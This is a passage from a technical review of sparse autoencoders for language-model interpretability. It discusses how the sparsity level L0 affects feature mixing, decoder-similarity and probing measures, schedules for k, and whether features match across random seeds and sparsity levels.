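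*SynthSAEBench* shows that reconstruction and feature recovery can also rank trained designs differently. Its autoencoders had L0 values from 15 to 45, on both sides of the true L0. Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which also train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input alone, had the best recovery but poor reconstruction. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions and so overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more variance but its recovery got worse. It apparently used the overlaps to reduce the reconstruction error.

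These results come from synthetic data in which every feature is a single direction. According to the benchmark's documentation, nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the settings are guesses. The tests can show that an autoencoder can have low error without learning the correct features, but the gap could be much larger or smaller in a language model.

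### Changing k during training

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so a training run may well start with the wrong $k$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether an autoencoder recovers if $k$ later reaches the correct value. They trained two autoencoders on the 50-feature data, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. They moved L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps, then held it there for another 5,000.

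The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features. The SAE that started at 2 improved but still had many incorrect latents at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the mixed latents form a local minimum that is hard to leave. At a low L0, training moves latents towards mixtures because these reduce the error. There is no comparable pressure at a high L0, so the latents can still change easily when the limit tightens.

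The theorem doesn't prove this explanation, because it covers the correct dictionary at a low $k$ and doesn't address whether a mixed dictionary is stable at the correct $k$. The second autoencoder also spent only a sixth of its training at an L0 of 11, and more time there might have repaired more of its latents.

Starting with a high $k$ and lowering it is safe only if $k$ stops near the true L0. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a single run in which $k$ fell slowly from 10 to 2 on data with a true L0 of about 5. At first, the latents for rare features were the least accurate. When $k$ reached 5, all the latents were correct. As $k$ fell further, the latents began to mix correlated features, and those for frequent features became inaccurate, as the theorem would predict.

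### Other work on lowering k gradually

Lowering $k$ during training is an old technique, but mostly for a different purpose. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), Makhzani and Frey used it to give every hidden unit a chance to learn when training on images of handwritten digits. With $k = 15$ from the start, the autoencoder tended to assign each hidden unit to a group of similar images in the first few passes through the data, then kept reinforcing those units while the others never trained. They therefore started at $k = 100$, lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, and kept it there for the second half.

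The value of $k$ also changed what the hidden units represented. At $k = 100$, the units responded to small local details of a digit, while at $k = 40$ they represented longer strokes. This fits the idea that each unit has to cover more of the input when fewer are active. Nobody knows the true features of handwritten digits, though, so it isn't clear which $k$ was closest to correct.

*SPARLING* (2023) trains networks with an extremely sparse intermediate layer and reports a failure much like that of the autoencoder that started at an L0 of 2. Networks that had to be very sparse from the beginning got stuck in a local minimum. Lowering the permitted density by a quarter each time held-out accuracy passed a target fixed this. However, the suggested cause is a lack of learning signal, not a dictionary that has learned well-fitting mixtures.

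*Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, lowers $k$ to its final value over the first 10 percent of training and reports better convergence. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains sparse codes for search and classification in which only two or four latents may be active. At $k = 2$, earlier methods left more than 80 percent of latents dead, and the usual auxiliary loss did little to help. *CSRv2* starts at $k = 64$ and lowers $k$ steadily over 70 percent of training. Together with its other changes to training, this reduced the share of dead latents to about 20 percent. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, training with the gradual schedule produced fewer dead latents and higher accuracy than training without it.

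Changing the sparsity target gradually during training doesn't always help much. In *SoftSAE* (2026), which trains with a softened version of TopK, removing the gradual changes to the sparsity target and to the sharpness of the selection made reconstruction only slightly worse. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) lowered $k$ from 500 to 50 over 50 passes through two sets of synthetic images. The procedure also reset inactive units, but 34 percent of all units were still dead at the end on one set and 63 percent on the other.

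These studies evaluate gradually lowering $k$ by dead latents, accuracy or reconstruction, none of which can detect whether latents mix features. A schedule that ends at $k = 2$ probably ends far below the true L0, where the synthetic experiments suggest latents will be mixed whatever the starting point. The five-feature autoencoder trained at an L0 of 1.8 started with a perfect dictionary and still lost it, so lowering $k$ slowly may keep latents from dying but still leave them mixed.

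## Whether a language model has a correct sparsity level

A language model's features are unknown, so researchers can't find the best L0 by comparing latents with them, as they can with synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead look for signs of feature mixing in the decoder directions. They conclude that an L0 of roughly 200 is right for their autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, and that most published autoencoders use too few latents per token.

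### Similarity between decoder directions

If two latents both contain part of the same feature, their directions point partly the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

Suppose the features are orthogonal, and each latent contains some of a shared feature $g$ besides its own feature $f_i$:

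$$d_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,f_i + \gamma_i\, g.$$

The cosine similarity of two such latents is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. It is 0 if neither contains $g$, and 0.04 if both contain it at 0.2. We average absolute values because some latents contain a positive part of a feature and others a negative part, so similarities of opposite sign would otherwise cancel.

On the synthetic data with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was lowest at roughly the same value when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions and so overlapped. For dictionaries of 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, the true L0 of the 25 most frequent features.

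Mixing a shared feature into several latents raises $c_{\text{dec}}$, but a low value doesn't prove that the latents are correct. The directions $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are orthogonal, yet each mixes two features. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, while the autoencoders trained on Gemma's twelfth layer score roughly 0.02 to 0.04. A dictionary of random directions would score about as well as the best trained ones, or better. The measure is only useful for comparing autoencoders that differ in L0 and little else.

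A high value can also come from redundancy, where two latents represent the same thing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats decoder similarity as a sign of this. But a few duplicates would hardly change the average. With 32,768 latents there are about 537 million pairs, so 10,000 pairs of identical latents would add only 0.00002. Raising the average by 0.02 would take a group of about 4,600 nearly identical latents, or the small overlaps across much of the dictionary that mixing would produce. Dead latents could also affect the average, because it includes them and they tend to be more common at low L0. Averaging only over latents that fire would rule this out.

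### Sweeps on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders at many values of L0 on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens, with three runs per L0.

They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on more than 100 probing tasks from a 2025 benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues. A typical task is to decide whether a text is in French. The test selects the few latents that carry the most information about the answer and trains a simple classifier on their values. A high score means a few latents are enough to recognise the concept.

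On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the synthetic data. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range of higher values, where it reached its minimum. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise and the peak in probing performance were at an L0 of around 200. In a further set of autoencoders on Gemma's layer 12, trained on a billion tokens each, the minimum for BatchTopK was near 200.

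The estimate of 200 for Gemma's layer 5 relies on the bend in the curve, whereas in the synthetic experiments the minimum indicated the true L0. The main reason to trust the bend is that it agrees with the probing results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially those that are too low, and combining it with other tests where possible. They think it is most useful in fields such as biology and chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled probing tasks.

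The probing results are unlikely to be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) later found this set of probing tasks to be the most reliable of the benchmarks he tested. When the classifier uses five latents, an accuracy difference of 0.008 between two autoencoders is larger than chance variation in the test would explain. The scores on Gemma's layer 12 range from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, though these are F1 scores instead of accuracies and use 16 latents instead of five.

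The exact position of the peak is less certain. When Chanin compared four very similar autoencoder designs using 16 latents per task, a different design scored best with each of three training seeds. Probing can therefore show that an L0 of 10 is worse than 200, but it may not distinguish 200 from 250.

Poor probing results at low L0 don't by themselves show that latents mix features. If only ten latents are active on a token, the one that the classifier needs will often be inactive, even if every direction in the dictionary is correct. Decoder similarity doesn't depend on which latents are active during the test, so it provides separate evidence. The argument for mixing is based on both measures getting worse at low L0.

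The sweeps cover only a few layers of two small models, because training a full range of autoencoders for every layer would have taken too much compute. They also use only one dictionary size. In the synthetic experiments, smaller dictionaries had a lower correct L0, so an L0 of 200 is at best an estimate for dictionaries of 32,768 latents.

### Finding L0 without a sweep

A full sweep requires many training runs, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 during a single run. Their procedure starts with L0 too high, because an autoencoder that has trained at too low an L0 may not recover. Every 100 steps, it changes L0 slightly and measures how much $c_{\text{dec}}$ has changed. It divides the change in $c_{\text{dec}}$ by the change in L0 to estimate a slope, then moves L0 in the direction that should lower $c_{\text{dec}}$.

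This procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The similarity takes many steps to respond to a change in L0 and is noisy from one step to the next. Its slope is also shallow around and above the best L0, so the procedure can easily overshoot into the range that damages the dictionary.

They discuss two other ways of choosing L0. One uses information theory to find the dictionary size and L0 that describe the activations most compactly. It can only compare autoencoders that reconstruct about equally well, so it can't choose an L0 for a fixed dictionary size. The other adds latents on each input until their combined size is close to that of the input, which usually gives an L0 much higher than most researchers consider practical. Neither method gives independent support for an L0 of 200.

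### Separate thresholds at high L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma's layer 12. At low L0, these had high decoder similarity and poor probing scores, like the BatchTopK autoencoders. JumpReLU's decoder similarity was lowest at an L0 of 250 to 300 and rose much less above that range than BatchTopK's did. At high L0, JumpReLU also had much better probing scores than BatchTopK.

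This may be because JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Latents differ in scale, so with BatchTopK's single threshold, the same L0 can be too low for one latent and too high for another.

To look for latents that mix features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how far training inputs point along each decoder direction. A latent that mixes many features should overlap slightly with most inputs, positively or negatively, which would widen the distribution of these values around zero. In the BatchTopK autoencoders, the distribution was wide at an L0 of 10 and of 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 the centre was narrower still, but a large hump appeared above 10. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had begun to mix features.

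The distribution combines all latents, so it doesn't show whether the hump comes from different latents than the narrow centre. More large values are also expected at an L0 of 750 than at 200, because almost four times as many latents are active. Following individual latents from one L0 to the next would be a better test, but the autoencoders were trained separately, so their latents have no fixed correspondence.

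The learned parameters provide some further support. JumpReLU's thresholds varied more between latents as L0 rose, which is expected if the latents needed different cut-offs. BatchTopK's encoder biases varied much more than JumpReLU's, perhaps because they had to make up for the common threshold. But the two designs also use different training losses, and in JumpReLU training the gradient passes through the thresholds to the other weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of JumpReLU's advantage comes from separate thresholds.

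### Measures that favour different L0 values

Probing examines only an autoencoder's encoder, and decoder similarity examines only its decoder. Chanin demonstrated this for probing by shuffling the decoder directions of an autoencoder from *Gemma Scope*, so that each latent kept its encoder weights but had another latent's decoder direction. He also tested an autoencoder with random weights and about the same L0.

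| Autoencoder | Probing accuracy | Automated explanation score | Separating attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The explanation score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. The last column shows whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity, such as which country a city is in, without changing others. Only this second test detected the shuffled decoder.

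Shuffling would not change $c_{\text{dec}}$ either, because the dictionary would still contain the same directions. An autoencoder could therefore do well on both measures that point to an L0 of 200 even if its latents fired on inputs that don't match their directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that a milder version can arise in ordinary training. A decoder direction may closely match a feature while its latent almost never fires for that feature, because other latents outrank it.

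A probing classifier can also ignore weak activations that occur when the concept is absent, because it learns a threshold for each latent. Someone reading the list of active latents on a token has no such threshold and would see these activations as false alarms. The L0 that scores best on probing may therefore be higher than the one a human reader would prefer.

Chanin tested this on 35 autoencoders trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data, with L0 values from 15 to 45. He measured how closely their decoder directions matched the true features, and used F1 to measure whether the latents fired on the right inputs. For four of the five designs, F1 was highest at the lowest L0 and fell steadily as L0 rose. For Matryoshka autoencoders, F1 peaked at an L0 of 25 to 30. The match between directions and features rose gently with L0 or levelled off. Even when the true features are known, the two measures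 give different best L0 values.

Probing accuracy correlated more strongly with how well the latents' directions matched those of the features than with F1, which measures whether the latents fire at the right times. For probes that used 16 latents to detect a single feature, the rank correlation was 0.49 with direction match and −0.22 with F1. For probes that detected a combination of features, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51. A peak in probing performance is therefore better evidence that the directions are good than that the latents fire at the right times.

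In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that their automatic method for explaining latents by token patterns worked best for autoencoders with many latents and a low L0. The method works better on latents that fire in simple patterns, and a low L0 helps by removing weak firings in varied contexts. But a latent that fires in a simple pattern can still mix features. A latent for French poetry with a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature would still fire mostly on French poetry, so token patterns could describe it well.

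Changing the encoder can also affect probing and explanation scores differently. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B with an encoder that scores latents by cosine similarity. Single-latent probing accuracy rose from 0.667 with a standard BatchTopK autoencoder to 0.808, while reconstruction was equally good and explanation scores were about the same, at 21.3 and 20.1 percent. The L0 at which probing accuracy peaks for BatchTopK may therefore not be the best one for other designs.

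### L0 in published autoencoders

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 of autoencoders listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, and in SAELens, a software library for training them. Most had an L0 below 100. They compared this with the 200 to 250 they consider correct for Gemma's layer 12, and concluded that the L0 of most autoencoders in use is too low.

The autoencoders on the list differ in dictionary size, model, and layer, so one target isn't enough to tell which of them are too sparse or by how much. But if the sweeps are representative, a typical L0 below 100 is well into the range where both decoder similarity and probing get worse.

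Studies from 2025 and 2026 use a wide range of L0 values. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses TopK with $k = 32$ and 131,072 latents. Its dictionary is four times as large as those in the sweeps, so it should need a higher L0, if anything. But its autoencoders take the output of one component within each layer as input, and fewer features may be active there.

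In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), ReLU autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B have an average L0 of 219 to 301. These values are close to the proposed range, but they came from an L1 penalty chosen in a validation sweep, and the autoencoders were trained on fewer than half a million tokens. Chanin himself used $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ on Gemma's layer 12 for part of his 2026 audit, where he aimed to compare benchmarks rather than find the best autoencoder.

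### L0 as a free choice

A language model may have no definite true L0, which is one argument for treating L0 as a free choice. Every feature in the synthetic data is either present or absent, but feature strengths in a language model might tail off gradually. The number of features active on a token would then depend on the minimum strength that counts as active. The correct L0 would depend on both this cut-off and the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses.

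Different uses also call for different numbers of active latents. A person can check 30 on a token more easily than 200, whereas a classifier can use hundreds. A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* agrees that there is a correct L0, but only if the goal is to extract the "true features". The commenter contrasts this goal with using autoencoders to find spurious correlations or to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. For those purposes, a latent that combines two features could be just as useful as two separate ones.

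The same commenter asked what the goal should be if a model has almost infinitely many features of decreasing importance. The reply was that this concerns dictionary size, since even then only a small number of features would hopefully be active on any one input. This addresses the total number of features, but leaves open how weak a feature must be to count as absent.

A stronger reply is that mixing can also harm practical uses. Researchers sometimes steer a language model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. If the latent mixes several features, steering can activate combinations of features that never occur in the model's training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. It can also add a negative part of a feature, which may not correspond to any concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain why steering with autoencoders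 has often been disappointing, though they did not test steering at different L0 values.

The evidence supports a minimum L0 better than it supports a single correct one. On the language models tested, decoder similarity and probing results were both worse when L0 was well below 200. Above 200, the similarity curve can be almost flat, and JumpReLU autoencoders still do well on probing at much higher values. This leaves a wide range of L0 values to choose from, mostly above 200, but most published autoencoders have an L0 below 200.

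A researcher who wants few active latents may be able to train at an L0 near 200 and lower $k$ at inference, rather than train at a low L0. Lowering $k$ this way leaves the directions unchanged but makes reconstruction worse. The researcher could then choose the inference $k$ to suit the purpose, while keeping the training $k$ high enough to limit mixing. The language-model sweeps don't test this, because they evaluate each autoencoder at the L0 it was trained for. A direct test would lower an autoencoder trained at 200 to 30 active latents and compare its probing scores with those of an autoencoder trained at 30.

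## Finding the same feature in dictionaries trained at different sparsity levels

Measuring how many features survive retraining requires pairing latents in the old dictionary with latents in the new one. The survival rate depends on the pairing method, how similar two latents must be to count as a match, and how much the dictionaries would differ because of their random starting weights alone.

### Pairing the latents

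Best match pairs each old latent with the new latent whose direction is most similar, so several old latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every old latent a different partner and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

Suppose a dictionary trained at a high $k$ has the directions $a_1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$, $a_2 = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$ and $a_3 = (0, 0, 1)$. A dictionary trained at a lower $k$ has $b_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $b_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ and $b_3 = (0, 0, 1)$. Their cosine similarities are:

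| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a cutoff of 0.7, best match pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, so all three old latents survive. One-to-one matching can use $b_1$ only once. The assignment with the highest total similarity, 2.4, pairs $a_2$ with $b_1$, $a_1$ with $b_2$, and $a_3$ with $b_3$. The similarity of $a_1$ and $b_2$ is 0.6, which is below the cutoff, so the survival rate drops to 67 percent.

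Best match correctly shows that every old direction has a close match in the new dictionary, but it does not show that one new latent has replaced two old ones. The result also depends on which dictionary the matching starts from. Only two of the three new latents have a close match in the old dictionary, because the nearest old direction to $b_2$ is $a_1$, at 0.6.

The two methods nearly agree when both dictionaries have the same $k$. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8 percent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) also found little difference. The methods may agree less when $k$ differs, because a latent that mixes features at a low L0 can be the best match for several latents in the old dictionary.

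### What counts as a match

Both groups use a cutoff of 0.7. This is far above chance, since the closest of 65,536 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1. But it isn't strict, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart. The mixed latent in the earlier two-feature example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, has a similarity of 0.83 to the first feature and would count as a match, so feature survival at this cutoff doesn't rule out mixing.

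Other studies avoid a cutoff by averaging the similarities. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a score based on one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{h} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{h} |\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})|,$$

where $\pi$ assigns each of the $h$ latents in $A$ a different partner in $B$. In the example, the score is $2.4/3 = 0.8$. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 percent of latents match. It could come from a dictionary in which every pair has a similarity of 0.8, or from one in which a fifth of the latents have no counterpart at all.

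Two latents can have similar decoder directions but fire on different inputs. In a toy model with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found 22 features with a decoder match of at least 0.90. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matching latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with two of 22 in a well-trained one. Paulo and Belrose guard against this by matching the encoder weights as well. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both similarities are at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same kind of test at several cutoffs.

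One can also compare firing patterns directly. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) records each latent's average activation on each of 50,000 images and computes the cosine similarity between these lists. On the image model CLIP, this measure ranked the tested methods in the same order as decoder similarity did.

Comparing firing patterns takes more care when $k$ differs, because a latent may lose its weak firings even if its direction stays the same. Suppose a latent has activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 on four texts at a high $k$, and its counterpart has 3, 0, 0 and 0 at a low $k$. Their cosine similarity is 0.87, but it falls to 0.5 if one records only whether each latent fired. Lost weak firings therefore reduce the similarity less when activation sizes are compared.

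For someone who wants to edit a model's behaviour, a feature's effect on the output may matter more than either measure. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of this effect, alongside how many have high decoder similarity. In the image model DINOv2, a larger share of matched pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

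### Separating sparsity from the random seed

Dictionaries can differ greatly even at the same $k$. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents and different random starting weights on a component of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two autoencoders shared only 42 percent of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

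A comparison across sparsity levels needs a second run at the original $k$, with a different seed, to show how much two runs differ when sparsity stays the same. Suppose 60 percent of the latents in an autoencoder trained at $k = 128$ have a match in another seed at 128, and 50 percent have a match in an autoencoder trained at 32. Half the latents have no match at 32, but 40 percent have no match in the other seed at 128 either, so the loss exceeds the disagreement between seeds by only 10 percentage points. A second run at 32 is also useful, because agreement between seeds can depend on $k$.

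Reusing one seed for every $k$ would not solve the problem, because dictionaries that start from the same weights may end up similar for that reason alone. Their latents may even keep the same indices. Paulo and Belrose, who learned from Google DeepMind researchers that all the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders started from the same seed, suspect that this contributed to the good matches another group had found between autoencoders on neighbouring layers.

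### How well seeds agree

Song and colleagues argue that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report consistency routinely. They trained seven designs on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents and three seeds, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds. Each run used 500 million tokens. They tried several sparsity settings per design, including $k$ from 20 to 640, and kept the setting with the highest PW-MCC.

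| Design | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 ($k = 20$) | 0.790 ($k = 80$) |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 ($k = 20$) | 0.740 ($k = 80$) |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 ($k = 20$) | 0.584 ($k = 80$) |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 (L0 of 40) | 0.741 (L0 of 40) |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.474 | 0.572 |

On each model, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka were most consistent at the same $k$, so a difference in $k$ doesn't explain the gaps between them. These scores are each design's best, so a typical autoencoder may be less consistent. On Pythia, $k = 20$ was the lowest value in the sweep, and a lower one might have scored higher.

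Gerasimov and colleagues measured consistency for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders at $k = 64$ on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and a billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. For every latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a best match of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of them. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. They also repeated the measurement for other values of $k$ and other designs:

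| Design | $k$ | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK with multi-level training | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |

TopK and BatchTopK are about equally consistent here, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK somewhat more consistent. Multi-level training made latents more stable, but the resulting dictionaries explained less variance. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that requiring a dictionary to work at several values of $k$ leaves fewer equally good alternatives that training with different seeds could produce.

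Dictionaries trained from different random seeds matched less closely as $k$ rose. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia 160M, but Song and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Gemma at values of $k$ including 20, 40 and 80, and found them most consistent at 80.

Higher agreement at a low $k$ doesn't show that the latents are better. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic experiments, the correlations between features determined how latents mixed them, so two seeds could well learn the same mixtures. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean $k$ is too low. When they trained on synthetic data with exactly eight active features per input, latents matched the true features best at $k = 8$. The match worsened sharply at lower $k$ and more gradually at higher $k$.

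Findings differ on how consistent autoencoders with an L1 penalty are between training runs. Song and colleagues found them among the least consistent, but Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with L1 than with TopK, and Gerasimov and colleagues classed 81 percent of latents as stable at an L0 of 62. Dead latents may explain some of the difference, because Song and colleagues' L1 autoencoders had many of them, and a latent that never learned a feature will rarely resemble the one it is matched with in another run.

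### Dictionaries trained at different values of k

Song et al. and Gerasimov et al. trained dictionaries at several values of $k$ but compared only those with the same $k$. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) directly compares dictionaries of the same size trained at a lower $k$ and at $k = 128$ for one of Google's Gemini models, using a matching cutoff of 0.7.

| Latents | Lower $k$ | Matched at $k = 128$ |
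|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 76.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 50.3% |

Most latents in the two smaller dictionaries survived a fourfold change in $k$. The largest dictionary had the lowest survival rate even though its $k$ only doubled, so the size of the change in $k$ doesn't fully explain the losses. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries have a smaller share of latents in common across seeds. Between 24 and about 50 percent of latents had no match. These figures are upper limits on the loss due to sparsity, because they include any differences that two seeds would show at the same $k$.

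The study also measured what share of each dictionary's latents reappeared in larger dictionaries. Replacing the smaller dictionary with its $k = 128$ version, with the larger ones unchanged, lowered this share by 9 to 16 percentage points: from 59.2 to 43.2 percent for the 512-latent dictionary, from 72.6 to 58.7 for 4,096 latents, and from 48.5 to 39.3 for 32,768. Part of this drop could be because dictionaries trained at a higher $k$ are less reproducible in general, as they were on GPT-2, rather than because the two values of $k$ favour different features.

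The toy experiments in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* show a much larger effect. The toy model represented 22 features, each present on 5 percent of inputs, so only about one was active at a time. TopK autoencoders trained at $k = 4$ recovered all the features, meaning that each feature had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to it. The share recovered fell to 53 percent at $k = 6$, 23 percent at $k = 9$ and 11 percent at $k = 13$. The standard deviation across three seeds was at most 13 percentage points, so variation between seeds can't explain the decline. But these autoencoders had 128 latents for 22 features in eight dimensions, and every $k$ was well above the true L0, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about language models.

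The consistency studies on Gemma 2 and GPT-2 measured how well dictionaries trained from different seeds agree at each of several values of $k$, but not whether features survive from one value of $k$ to another. To measure survival, one could train dictionaries from two or more seeds at each $k$, with the same data and dictionary size, and match their features both within and across values of $k$.

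### A core of recurring latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a small set of latents that stay useful when the rest of the autoencoder is retrained. They used 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and started from a published Matryoshka autoencoder, whose first part is trained to reconstruct the input without the rest.

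They scored each latent in this first part by how much it affects the model's next-token loss. On token $u$, let $a_{u,j}$ be the value of latent $j$, $d_j$ its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $g_u$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in that vector. The latent's contribution is

$$|a_{u,j}\,(g_u \cdot d_j)|.$$

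If a latent has a value of 2 and the loss changes at a rate of 0.05 along its direction, the latent contributes 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. A latent's overall score is the 99th percentile of its contributions across tokens, which favours latents with occasional large contributions over those with consistently small ones. Martin-Linares and Ling kept a core, the smallest set of latents that together accounted for 90 percent of the total score. They copied the core's encoder directions into a new autoencoder, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch, including all the decoder directions. Then they scored the latents again and chose the next core.

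After seven such cycles at $k = 320$, 197 latents (about 0.3 percent of the dictionary) were in both of the last two cores. To check that these latents were useful, Martin-Linares and Ling trained another autoencoder with a frozen core of 197 random encoder directions. The random core's activity fell towards zero during training, while the selected core stayed in use.

These latents recurred in a weaker sense than those that match between independent runs, because each new autoencoder received the old encoder directions and only had to learn decoder directions that made them useful.

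Martin-Linares and Ling froze the 197 core encoder directions in new autoencoders trained at $k$ from 20 to 640. The results show that the directions can be reused at other sparsity levels, but they don't show that training at those levels would have found them. Reuse worked less well at the lowest values of $k$, where automated explanation scores dropped sharply. The core was exempt from the limit on active latents in these runs, though applying the limit to the whole dictionary gave similar overall trends.

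They also ran four cycles separately at each of several values of $k$. Many latents carried over from one core to the next at $k = 160$ and 320, but few did at 20 to 80, and training failed at 640 after the first cycle. Their comparison doesn't test whether the cores chosen at 160 and 320 contain the same features.

### What predicts a match

The best evidence on which latents reappear comes from different seeds at the same $k$. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs of their Pythia TopK autoencoders by how often the latents fired:

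| Firings per million tokens | Number of pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents fired more often, on an average of 0.44 percent of tokens versus 0.18 percent for unstable ones. But frequency leaves much of the difference in stability unexplained. In the autoencoders of Paulo and Belrose, the most frequent latents tended to match in every run and the rarest in none, yet many unmatched latents fired more often than some that matched in every run.

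Stable latents were also more likely than unstable ones to have large average activations. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones to offset their lower frequency. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and made the language model's predictions only modestly worse. Removing the stable ones did much more damage.

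Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. Automatically written descriptions of unstable latents often mention fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. The term "substring" appears in 38.9 percent of these descriptions, compared with 11.3 percent of those for stable latents. Stable latents more often respond to phrases and grammatical constructions.

A latent without a match may still represent something that every run captures. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs span similar subspaces, so each run covers much the same region of activation space but divides it into different directions. They reproduced this in synthetic data by placing 20 of 100 features in a two-dimensional plane. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly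 every run. Retraining at a different $k$ could also change individual directions while leaving the subspace mostly intact.

A feature's frequency may predict whether it survives a change in $k$ less well than it predicts whether different seeds agree on it. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature experiment, the latents for the most frequent features had the worst mixing at a low L0. A frequent feature could therefore have a stable latent in every run at $k = 128$ but no match at $k = 32$.

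## Training one autoencoder for many sparsity levels

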